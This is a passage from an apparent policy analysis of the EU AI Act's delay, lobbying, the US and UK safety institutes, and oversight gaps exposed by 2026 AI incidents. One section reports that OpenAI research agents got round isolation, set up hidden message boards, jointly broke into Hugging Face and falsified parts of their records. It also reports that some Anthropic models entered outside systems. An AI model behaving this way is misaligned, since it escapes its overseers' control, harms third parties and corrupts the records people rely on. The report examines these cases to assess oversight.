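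About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the summit's declaration in favour of open, inclusive and ethical AI. The United States and the United Kingdom refused, apparently for opposite reasons, as the Law Gazette pointed out. Vance objected to excessive caution, while a British spokesperson said the text did not deal adequately with global governance or "harder questions around national security". The British government denied that it was following the United States.

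The British explanation fits the renaming of UK AISI three days later, which also stressed security. But the government had another reason to stay close to the United States, since President Trump had just decided to put tariffs on steel and aluminium. UKAI, a British trade body, welcomed the refusal partly because it preserved opportunities to work with American partners. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC it was hard to find anything in the declaration that the government disagreed with.

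Trade threats against the EU continued through 2025. In August, Trump threatened additional tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered discriminatory against American technology companies. He mainly targeted taxes and laws on online platforms, but European officials could not be sure that he would spare the AI Act. During that summer's trade dispute, the EU called its digital rules non-negotiable while preparing to simplify them, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*.

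The campaign for a pause began to attract governments in June. On 6 June Poland, which held the Council's rotating presidency, proposed a "stop-the-clock" mechanism for parts of the AI Act. Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation of certain parts* reports that the technology commissioner left open the possibility of a delay. Helzer and Torres (2025) announced the US Chamber of Commerce's strong support for the Polish proposal the same day.

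Later that month the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, became the first head of government to call for a pause, according to Privacy Daily's *Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying Measure* (2025). He planned to raise it with the other EU leaders. The Czech Republic also supported a pause, as did Denmark, which took over the Council presidency from Poland in July.

On 3 July the heads of 46 European companies and associations asked von der Leyen for a "two-year clock-stop". They included the leaders of ASML, Philips, Siemens and Mistral (Kroet, 2025, *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*). The pause would have covered general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems (The Sun Malaysia, *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules*), moving their duties to August 2027 and August 2028 respectively. The signatories wanted the EU to put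 "regulatory quality over speed" (quoted in Silicon Canals). Until then, the lobbying against the Act had come mainly from large American technology companies, according to heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*.

The Commission initially rejected the companies' request for a pause. It would not offer a general grace period "at this stage", according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. The duties for general-purpose models began on schedule in August. Mistral, which had asked for the pause, signed the code of practice that summer.

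Opponents of a pause responded within a week. On 9 July, more than 40 organisations and nine individuals, most of them academics, signed 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). The organisations included Amnesty International, the consumer federation BEUC and the European Disability Forum. The signatories wanted the Commission to enforce the Act as it stood, and to conduct a full impact assessment and public consultation before proposing any changes. They also complained that the Commission had not yet set up the advisory forum through which the Act gives civil society a formal say in how it is applied.

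### Meetings, money and matching texts

Most of the evidence on lobbying comes from Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence. Using the EU's transparency register, they calculated that the digital industry's annual lobbying budget rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025 (Agence Europe, *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*). They also counted 146 official meetings between large technology companies and the Commission in the first half of 2025, and 232 with members of the European Parliament, or about three per working day in total (Marinescu, 2025, *Big Tech has allocated 151 million euros to undermine EU legislation*).

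The totals show that the industry had money and access, but not how much of either it used on the AI Act. Companies declare their own spending in the register, and the €151 million covers lobbying on every EU law that affects the industry. The total also depends on which companies researchers include. Agence Europe's *Tech giants top lobbying spending, shelling out €73 million* gives a figure less than half as large for 2026 because it covers only large technology companies. Meeting records usually list a subject, but not what anyone said or whether it changed an official's mind.

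*Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026), by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, examines lobbyists' influence by comparing the Commission's proposals with lobbying papers. Some passages match closely. Dot Europe, an association whose members include large technology companies, wanted to exempt providers from registration if they had declared their systems not high-risk, and the Commission proposed the same exemption. Google wanted companies to be allowed to use sensitive data to look for bias in all AI systems and general-purpose models, and the Commission proposed that too.

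Similar wording does not prove that one text caused the other, because the Commission could have reached the same conclusion on its own or heard it from a member state. The comparison also focuses on requests that succeeded. The results are more mixed when it includes a request that failed and follows the others through to the final law.

| Request in 2025 | Who made it | Commission's proposal | Final law |
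|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year pause for general-purpose models | 46 heads of companies and associations | No pause | No pause |
| Two-year pause for high-risk systems | The same | Up to 16 months for Annex III, 12 for Annex I | 16 and 12 months |
| Start high-risk duties at least 12 months after the standards | DigitalEurope | 6 or 12 months after a readiness decision, with final dates | Fixed dates, regardless of standards |
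| No registration for systems declared not high-risk | Dot Europe | Accepted | Rejected, but with two fewer entries |
| Sensitive data for bias checks in all systems and models | Google | Accepted | Accepted, with stricter conditions |

Companies had more success with the Commission than with Parliament and the Council. Even the Commission did not give them everything, since it set a final date for the delay, which DigitalEurope's formula lacked. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also found that Meta had held 38 meetings with far-right members of Parliament since the 2024 elections, compared with one in the previous term. Far-right parties supported the Commission's plan, but 569 members backed the position Parliament adopted in March 2026, far more than the far right could supply.

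### Should duties wait for standards?

The most widely shared argument for the delay was the readiness argument. Its supporters reason that companies need harmonised standards to meet the high-risk duties, that the standards would not exist by August 2026, and that a government should not enforce duties companies have no reasonable way of meeting. *Help Europe Lead in AI*, a joint letter published by the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of small technology firms, appeared on a web page with two countdowns, one to the duties and the other to the standards.

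The claim that companies need standards is true of only some duties. An engineer who has to show that a medical device is accurate enough needs to know how to measure accuracy and what level is acceptable, but an employer does not need a technical standard to tell workers that software is evaluating them. This is a reason for partial application, in which the duties that depend on standards wait and the others begin on time.

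In their joint opinion of January 2026, the EU's data protection bodies accepted that there were objective reasons for delay (National Law Review), but asked Parliament and the Council to consider keeping the original dates for some obligations, such as transparency (Pingen). Lawmakers kept the August 2026 date for telling people that they are talking to a chatbot. They postponed the main high-risk duties together, including those for employers.

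Defenders of the block postponement can reply that the duties depend on one another. An employer must follow the provider's instructions for use, and a provider with no duties yet may not have written adequate instructions. But an employer can still inform its workers without them.

Interim guidance could have reduced the need for standards. The Commission could have adopted common specifications, and the code of practice had already substituted for standards for general-purpose models. The high-risk rules are harder to cover this way because they apply to thousands of different products and to small firms without lawyers. InnovationAus' *Tech lobby group urges EU leaders to pause AI Act* cites a survey in which more than two-thirds of European businesses said they struggled to understand their responsibilities under the Act. Amazon Web Services, which commissioned or ran the survey, has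 an interest in the result, but the finding is plausible given how much guidance was missing.

Nobody seriously disputed that the standards were late, but people disagreed about who was responsible. The organisations behind the July 2025 letter held that industry representatives were "mainly responsible for delaying this process", because companies dominate the committees that write the standards. If so, postponing the duties rewards companies for a delay they mainly caused.

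Their evidence is stronger on industry's influence over the committees than on deliberate delay. Standards that need agreement among experts from many countries are often late, and the committees had to start before the Act was final. Most of the small firms that would benefit from more time had no seat on the committees. But the incentive to delay is real, whatever caused this delay. Under DigitalEurope's formula, companies with seats on the committees could have put off their own duties by working slowly. The fixed dates in the AI Omnibus prevent that, unless lawmakers postpone them again.

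Governments had a similar incentive. According to Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*, the Center for Democracy & Technology warned of a "vicious circle" in which the prospect of a pause leads member states to delay naming their authorities, and the missing authorities then become another reason for the pause.

The principle that governments should not enforce impossible duties is hard to reject, but governments can follow it without postponing the duties. The EU could have started the high-risk duties in August 2026 and suspended fines for a year or more, as it did for general-purpose models. Companies would then have had to make a reasonable effort to comply, and a recruitment tool first sold in 2027 would not have gained a lasting exemption from the rules.

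Suspending fines would not have worked for every product. Where the law requires an independent assessor and none exists, a company cannot lawfully sell its system even if nobody fines it. But providers of most Annex III systems assess their own systems, so suspending fines would have been feasible for recruitment and credit scoring. The lack of readiness therefore justifies a delay limited to some products and technical requirements better than it justifies the broad delay that the EU adopted.

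Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, said at a conference in 2025 that companies "need time and need to know what it is they have to adhere to", but that delay was acceptable only up to a point (IAPP's *Navigate 2025*).

### Did the rules cost Europe investment?

The competitiveness argument depends on the claims that complying with the Act is expensive, that this expense discourages investment in Europe, and that relief would help European companies catch up.

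When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that a provider would spend about €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements for an average high-risk system costing €170,000, and another €3,000 to €7,500 on having it checked. Together that is between 5% and 9% of the price. The estimate assumes that the provider already has some quality procedures. A start-up that has to set these up from nothing would pay more, especially as a share of its revenue. The Star's *Explainer-Will the EU delay enforcing its AI Act?* (2025) reports a concern that European companies have smaller compliance teams than their American competitors.

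The European Commission expected the AI Omnibus to save €297 million to €433 million, which is less than one euro per EU resident. The largest item in the Jacques Delors Centre's analysis of that estimate is €222.75 million a year from ending companies' duty to ensure their staff's AI literacy. If the Commission's total is also an annual figure, this change accounts for half to three-quarters of it. Parliament and the Council kept a weaker version of the duty, so companies will save less than the Commission expected.

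Abolishing registration for systems declared not high-risk would have saved €100 per company and €148,500 a year in total, which implies about 1,500 companies. An authority could easily have spent more than that finding these systems without a register. The Jacques Delors Centre mainly criticises the Commission for calculating savings without subtracting such costs. The Commission also left out the harm to people who lose protection and the cost to companies that had already prepared for August 2026.

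The Commission reported one cost separately, estimating that the AI Office would need 53 full-time staff for its new tasks, 15 of whom it could transfer from other work. The remaining 38 are probably the "additional 38 people" AP mentioned in August 2026.

Even when average costs are low, the prospect of regulation can discourage a company before any duty applies. An investor choosing between Paris and San Francisco may worry less about a €7,000 bill than about whether a product will be legal in two years. The heads of the 46 companies and associations argued more broadly that unclear and overlapping rules threatened both European AI developers and the ability of other industries to use AI "at the scale required by global competition".

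But Europe had fallen behind in AI long before the Act. When the companies wrote their letter, only the Act's bans and literacy duty applied. The Jacques Delors Centre points to other causes that probably matter more, including barriers in the single market, obstacles to investment and the market power of a few large firms. Draghi's list was similar, although he gave regulation more weight. Because these causes operate at the same time, the Act's effect is hard to isolate, and a company that blames the Act for a cancelled investment may have had several reasons.

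It is also unclear whether relief would favour European companies. The Act applies equally to American companies that sell in the EU, so they benefit from the same delay. Fixed costs weigh more heavily on small firms, which is a reason to lighten their documentation requirements, but large companies can afford lawyers to exploit loopholes. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance campaigned for more time but still warned the Commission not to create "new advantages for foreign tech incumbents", according to the Jacques Delors Centre.

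Delaying the duties does little to reduce their cost. A company that must comply in December 2027 instead of August 2026 saves sixteen months of running costs, but it must still pay for the documentation, testing and quality procedures if it wants to launch a new system after that. If the duties cost too much for what they achieve, it makes more sense to change them, so the competitiveness argument supports the AI Omnibus's simpler forms better than its new dates.

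### Would caution let China win?

Vance told the Paris summit that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", according to a transcript in The Spectator. People who share his view believe that leadership in AI will bring decisive economic and military advantages, that safety bodies and rules slow developers down, and that China will take the lead if Western developers lose time. Companies lobbying in Brussels used similar language. In a lobbying paper quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, Meta called for the EU to pause the AI Act so that it could reform the law without "falling behind in the global AI race".

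The belief that leadership in AI matters is the least controversial of these, though people disagree about how long a lead would last. UK AISI found that leading open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity, which suggests that some leads are short. A supporter of Vance could answer that a short lead is easier to lose, so every month matters.

The institutes could hardly have delayed developers by many months, because they could not block a release and their automated tests took days or weeks. A developer must assign engineers to help the testers, and it may postpone a launch to fix a problem the testers find. But most developers would want to fix a serious weakness before criminals or a foreign intelligence service found it.

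A more reasonable fear is that voluntary tests would lead to compulsory ones, and then to a licence for every new model. This fear had some basis, because the British government had planned to give UK AISI legal powers. The rivalry argument is stronger against the AI Act than against the institutes, because binding law can slow a company far more than a voluntary test can. But the original Act did not require the Commission to approve a general-purpose model before it went on sale.

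The comparison with China is also less simple than Vance implied. China signed the Paris declaration that the United States rejected, and its vice-premier said that Beijing wanted to help set global rules. The declaration was non-binding, so the signature is weak evidence of Chinese caution. But as InnovationAus notes, China also regulates AI at home to maintain social stability and state control. Chinese developers therefore face regulation too, even if it protects the state more than the public.

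Rivalry between countries can also be an argument for testing, on national-security grounds. If a model can help an attacker break into a power grid, a government needs to know before its rivals do. Government testers can use classified knowledge that companies lack, and they can examine Chinese models for weaknesses and hidden influence. The Trump administration accepted much of this reasoning from the start. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, the American institute kept its work on cyber, biological and chemical risks when it became CAISI. Carvao (2025) saw the new name as a shift from long-term risk reduction and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness.

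In 2026 the administration moved further towards testing. CAISI began to support tests in classified settings, and the White House wanted American agencies to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models before UK AISI could. The administration probably did not believe that testing would make the US lose the race, since it made its own tests a condition for sharing models with an ally.

Vance's defenders can argue that the policy was consistent, because the administration had opposed regulation, as well as research on subjects such as bias, but had never opposed security testing. That is a fair reading of CAISI's mandate, but in his speech Vance dismissed concern about safety in general. On the defenders' reading, rivalry with China could justify dropping some subjects and resisting foreign laws, but not leaving CAISI short of money and without a permanent director, both of which weakened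 American security testing.

### Which pressure decided the outcome

Poland proposed the mechanism for the EU's delay four weeks before European companies sent their letter demanding a pause, and the Commission refused a general pause when the letter arrived. The delay was therefore not a simple case of the Commission obeying the companies. By the time the Commission proposed a narrower pause four and a half months later, the standards were still missing, Denmark had kept up the pressure within the Council, and Trump had repeated his trade threats. Any of these could have changed the Commission's mind, and the published documents do not show which did.

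The EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems but kept the dates for general-purpose models, which suggests that the delay had more to do with readiness than with American pressure. The code for general-purpose models was finished, but the high-risk standards were not. If American pressure had been decisive, the general-purpose rules would probably have been among the first to be delayed, because most of the leading developers are American. This evidence is not conclusive, since those duties had already begun by November 2025 and most of the companies had signed the code, which made a reversal awkward.

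Late standards do not explain everything either. They are no reason to postpone an employer's duty to inform workers, abolish a €100 registration or lower fines for medium-sized companies. Those changes fit the Commission's wider campaign to reduce burdens on business. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026), which welcomed the final deal, presents the law as a boost to competitiveness and the new dates as a way to have standards ready in time. Most likely, late standards made a delay acceptable to a broad majority, and the campaign to reduce burdens determined how much else went into the law.

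A full impact assessment would have made the postponement easier to judge, because the Commission would have had to compare it with alternatives such as partial application or suspended fines and explain why it preferred its own plan. The Commission maintained that the amendments were too technical for such a comparison. The Jacques Delors Centre replied that the Commission could at least have examined how a delay would affect the people whom the high-risk rules protect.

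The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, ruled on a similar dispute in June 2026. The *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026) found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared three sets of proposals, on corporate sustainability, migrant smuggling and farming. The Commission had skipped impact assessments because it considered the proposals urgent, but its rules did not define urgency. It had also given its own departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the sustainability proposal.

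The decision did not cover the AI Omnibus, which the Commission had justified differently, so it is not evidence that the AI proposal was improper. But it shows that critics were objecting to a wider habit at the Commission. In April 2026 the Commission listed circumstances that could make a proposal urgent, including legal deadlines and a "political context creating a need for urgent action". The August 2026 start date would probably have qualified as a legal deadline.

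The final law appeared in the Official Journal nine days before the high-risk duties were due to begin, so an assessment of several months, started in November 2025, could have made the postponement come too late. But Poland had raised the idea of a postponement in June 2025. If the Commission had started an assessment then, it would have had more than five months before making its proposal.

The missing impact assessment may also have legal consequences. According to the Jacques Delors Centre, the EU's Court of Justice does not always require a formal assessment, but lawmakers must have enough information to judge whether a measure is proportionate. The centre sees a particular legal risk where changes reduce the protection of fundamental rights. That risk is clearer for the parallel plans to narrow data protection law than for the postponement, for which the EU's own data protection bodies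 saw objective reasons.

Industry lobbying explains much less of what happened to the American institute. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had asked Congress in 2024 to establish the institute in law, and OpenAI later asked for more funding for CAISI. The change of mandate followed the new administration's views, and the struggle over publication in 2026 was mainly between officials. The British government publicly gave security as its reason both for its refusal in Paris and for renaming its institute. It would take internal records to establish whether ministers also wanted to please Washington.

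## What the incidents of 2026 showed about oversight capacity

In June 2026 the US government forced two of the most advanced AI models off the market, and over the summer AI agents broke into several organisations' systems. These events tested whether public bodies could find out what a developer had done, make it answer questions and inform the public. Companies found most of the problems themselves, and the fullest independent account of the worst breach came from a nonprofit working under conditions the developer set.

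### Eighteen days without Mythos and Fable

On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, then Anthropic's most advanced models, and the company switched both off. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026) reports that the government acted on national-security grounds. Two weeks later it let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (The Indian Express, 2026) calls the controls the first major case of the US applying export law directly to AI models instead of chips.

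The government has not said publicly who found a problem with the models or what it was. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, writes that even Anthropic never learned the reasons. That may be too strong, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks "associated with the models" (quoted in Hindustan Times, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*). The two sides had therefore probably discussed particular risks, but neither has published them.

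Transformer, citing Politico, lists seven officials who took part in the first discussions. None of them worked at CAISI, although it had apparently tested one of the models. CAISI's director held technical meetings with Anthropic and other officials the following Monday. The treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff later pressed the Commerce Department to restore access. Nobody outside the government can tell whether CAISI's results supported the restrictions, because the administration told CAISI that same month to stop publishing its assessments.

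The US government had a strong legal power and a team able to examine the models, but it made little use of the team when it exercised the power. Other developers could not tell from the episode what would make their own models too dangerous to release.

The White House also gained influence over releases in this episode, which complicates the claim that American oversight simply became weaker. Lutnick's letter requires Anthropic to work with the government on future model releases and to report malicious activity. OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners after talks with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the need for extensive safety tests but objected to "the government picking the customers".

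### The breach of Hugging Face

The worst breach of the summer was carried out mainly by an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. In July the company was testing how well several models could exploit software weaknesses. It ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, and with fewer safeguards than its public products have. OpenAI meant most of the agents to work separately and offline, but they got round both restrictions and together broke into Hugging Face, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, also took part.

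| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board and the internet |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security team opens an incident after an outage, then rebuilds the affected system |
| 8 July | With tests running again, agents create a new message board |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was responsible |
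| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly admits its involvement |
| 2 August | The EU's enforcement powers over general-purpose models begin |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish separate reports |

Hugging Face noticed the attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had contained the attack and informed law enforcement five days before OpenAI came forward. OpenAI's own alert came eight days after its agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency* (Shah, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, then flew to San Francisco and publicly asked OpenAI to share the agents' complete records with independent researchers. He might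 eventually have obtained the records through a lawsuit, but he had no quick way to compel OpenAI to share them.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out that OpenAI had missed several chances to stop the agents. The people who responded to the July outage did not know what their colleagues had seen in May. OpenAI also had a system that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but was not using it on these tests. The company estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Although OpenAI was assessing its own product in hindsight, the estimate suggests that an ordinary internal control could have prevented the attack.

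Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objects to saying that the agents went rogue. "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards," he says in The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026). Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University considers the attack the most autonomous cyber operation by a language model so far. They can both be right, since the agents chose the target under conditions that people had set. Cools's point is more useful for oversight, because an inspector can check how a company isolates its tests before an incident happens.

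### An investigation on the developer's terms

The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent six days at OpenAI, examined about 1,300 records of individual agents and found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

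In July OpenAI said that its models were seeking secret information to cheat on the test. The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records examined. A regulator that asks a developer for its logs may therefore receive records that the developer's own models have altered, even if the developer is honest.

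But OpenAI limited the investigation, excluding the earlier incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and the company's response. The investigators could therefore describe what the agents did much better than they could judge the people who had missed the warnings. OpenAI could also remove non-public information and allowed only thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The report states that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted.

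METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigators acknowledge that their wish not to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future affected some drafting and redaction decisions. A public investigator with a right of entry would not have this concern, because it would not depend on invitations. The investigators stand by their conclusions, and OpenAI extended the original two-day visit when they pointed out gaps in the data.

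Public bodies did much less. FedScoop reported that Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the bill to put CAISI into law, said at a House hearing the day after OpenAI's admission that the attack showed how urgent CAISI's work was. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and called decisions by OpenAI's leaders "reckless", as Kapko reported in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (2026). A senator can write to a company but needs a committee's backing to force it to answer.

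Federal prosecutors and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand documents in their own investigations, but it is unclear which law OpenAI might have broken. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a debate over whether to rely on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the FTC's rules or a new law. The Act was written for human hackers, and its main offences require knowledge or intent. A prosecutor would have trouble proving either against a company whose agents did something it had not expected. The EU's AI Office could demand answers without first identifying an offence, but only from 2 August, twelve days after OpenAI's admission.

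### What others found, and when

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs for similar cases. It found three in which its models had entered the systems of outside organisations, according to Hardwareluxx. The company had misconfigured the tests, which left the models connected to the internet. The models got in through ordinary security lapses rather than newly discovered flaws.

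Three cases in 140,000 runs is a low rate, but Anthropic apparently did not look for them until a competitor's accident prompted it to, and outsiders cannot check whether there were only three. METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, and wants developers to log every case and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones. Many of those incidents were probably minor, but public bodies still depended on companies to find and report them.

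In June, someone or something involved in an AI incident accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not receive a report until September, two to four months later. Unless officials had noticed the access themselves, they could not check during that time whether patients' records were safe.

UK AISI is the main example of a public body finding problems first, and its discoveries appear in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6. According to Transformer, the institute also works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and supplies evidence to regulators, so its findings can reach officials who have powers it lacks.

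Yet GPT-5.6 Sol later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. This does not mean that the institute's tests were poor, because the institute mainly examines what customers could do with a model, and the July attack came from a developer's own use of its models with safeguards reduced. OpenAI found afterwards that the instructions and software around its public chatbot could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems in such a test. The internal research model was not intended for release, so an agreement to test models before release might not have covered it. Governments designed the institutes to check products, but most of the incidents of 2026 happened in laboratories.

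### Three public bodies compared

The British budget and part of the American one are estimates by outsiders, and the staff figures are not from the same date.

| Part of oversight capacity | US: CAISI | UK: UK AISI | EU: AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal powers | None over developers | None over developers | Can demand information, evaluate models and order changes; fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, since August 2026 |
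| Money | $10 million a year, plus about $5 million from a temporary loan | About £60 million to £70 million a year | €46.5 million to set up; no comparable annual figure |
| Staff | About a dozen in October 2024; current number unclear | More than three times CAISI's | About 36 in the unit for the most capable models; about 145 in the whole Office |
| Access to models | By agreement; more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, often with safeguards reduced | By agreement; interrupted in September 2026 at the White House's request | Legal right to models on the EU market; disputed for models still in testing |
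| Independence | White House removed one director after four days; no permanent director in November 2026 | Part of a ministry, which can change its remit | Part of the Commission, which also promotes AI |
| Publication | Methods, but no findings on particular models since June 2026 | Publishes findings without sensitive details | No findings on particular developers by early December 2026 |

UK AISI's main weakness is that it has no right of access, the AI Office's is that it has too few staff, and CAISI's is that it isn't free to publish what it finds. Cooperation could make up for some of this, for example if UK AISI shared its methods with the AI Office. But test results often contain a developer's secrets, and an institute that depends on voluntary access may hesitate to pass them to an authority that can fine the developer.

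### Promises, a task force and state laws

After the incidents, the US government relied mainly on voluntary commitments, while some states had passed laws of their own.

| Substitute | What it can compel | From when |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Nothing | Signed 29 September 2026 |
| Super Intelligence Force | Nothing by itself | Announced 4 October 2026 |
| Outside evaluators | Nothing; the developer decides on access | Whenever a developer agrees |
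| California's SB 53 | Published safety framework; reports of certain incidents, normally within 15 days | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's AI safety law | Registration, published safety framework and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours | Registration deadline 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois' law on AI in employment | Notice from employers that use AI in decisions such as hiring | 1 January 2026 |

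The accord is a single page signed by President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its four layers of protection: internal controls, a team to check that they work, outside audits and oversight by the board. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* quotes the companies' further promise to prevent their systems from hacking or gaining access "in unintended ways", behavior that closely matches the July attack.

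If companies keep these promises, they will fix some of the failures at OpenAI, where one team's observations did not reach another. But nobody can fine a company that breaks them. AP reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. Three weeks earlier Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, had claimed to have "a protocol and path" for carrying out the accord, according to *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), an article on the conservative website RedState. Both statements could be true if the protocol exists but is secret. Much also depends on whether the auditors may publish what they find, since METR's experience shows how much a developer can keep out of an independent report.

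Clayton chairs the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that coordinates federal AI policy. At its first meeting, in mid-October, it asked the president's science advisers to study risks to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological risks, and control over models. It has 120 days to report to the president, so its report is due in the first half of February 2027.

The Force cannot give developers orders, although its vice-chairs include the head of the FTC, which can investigate companies. Its most important task may be to consider whether the law should require developers to tell the government about breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get round safeguards. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that this question is in the Force's charter. A legal duty to report would end the government's reliance on voluntary disclosure,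 but it would probably need an act of Congress. Representative Lori Trahan, who helped draft the Great American AI Act, criticised the Force for lacking a lasting strategy authorised by Congress.

Only the state laws in the table bind developers. California's SB 53 was already in force during the incidents. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office. They must also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This requirement covers even models that a developer never releases, which the institutes' pre-release tests may miss.

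But California defines an incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and the attack on Hugging Face caused neither. A separate category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if doing so materially increases catastrophic risk. The falsified records might qualify, but OpenAI could argue that they did not increase the risk enough.

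New York began registering large developers in November, according to AI Policy Daily's *Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* (2026). Its law applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A 72-hour reporting deadline could make a large difference in a case like the Medicare one, if the developer knew about the access for weeks before reporting it. It would have made less difference at OpenAI if the 72 hours had started only when the company understood what had happened, because OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident one day after connecting its agents to the attack. If the 72 hours had started with the observations in late May, the state might have known about the problem six weeks before the breach.

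### What would have differed without the rollbacks

The EU's postponement of the high-risk duties did not affect these incidents, because those duties do not cover a developer's tests of its own models. Even on the original timetable, the duties would have begun on 2 August, after the attack on Hugging Face.

The EU's powers over general-purpose models were relevant to the incidents, but they took effect on their original date. A larger AI Office might have analysed the companies' answers faster, and it might have built enough expertise during the first year to ask about test environments informally. Even with more staff, it could not have compelled an answer in July, because those powers had not yet taken effect.

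The changes to CAISI are more likely to have mattered, especially in June. With a respected permanent director, CAISI might have persuaded officials to restrict only certain uses of Mythos and Fable, or to restore access sooner. It might also have confirmed that the order was necessary. If it had still been able to publish, other developers and Congress could at least have seen some of the evidence. This is speculative, because the president's advisers could have ignored a stronger institute too.

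More money for CAISI would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. With its share of the extra $47.7 million that NIST had requested for fiscal 2025, CAISI could have hired people to study how agents behave when they cannot complete a task, and it might have warned developers that agents could break out of a test. But it had no right to inspect OpenAI's laboratory. The money would have helped more after the attack. CAISI could then have offered to lead the investigation, using classified expertise that METR lacks, though it would still have needed OpenAI's permission to enter.

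One American rollback did remove a reporting requirement. In January 2025, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs, security measures and safety tests. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports but had not finalized it. These reports could have covered an unreleased research model if its training run was large enough, and they might have prompted officials to ask how OpenAI isolated its agents. But they would have contained only what the company knew, and in June its leaders did not yet understand what the agents were doing.

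Britain's lack of an AI bill mattered more for officials' access to models than for the breaches, because a legal right to test models would have given British officials little control over an experiment inside an American company.

A duty to report unauthorised behaviour by agents during internal tests, together with a public body able to act on the report, would most clearly have changed the course of the July attack. None of the three governments had fully created such a duty, so there was none to withdraw in 2025 or 2026.

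### Who goes without protection while the high-risk duties wait

The EU's delay affects other people, and its harm is less visible than that of a cyberattack. Job applicants ranked by a high-risk system must wait until December 2027 for protections such as notice from the employer and bias checks by the provider. They must wait longer if the employer uses an exempt older system.

The same sixteen-month wait applies to people whose loan applications, exam results or welfare claims pass through such systems. Many will never know that software contributed to a decision, so they are unlikely to complain or appear in any list of incidents. The Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems. That right is not in the postponed sections, but it depends on the rules that define high-risk systems, so it probably has little effect until those rules apply.

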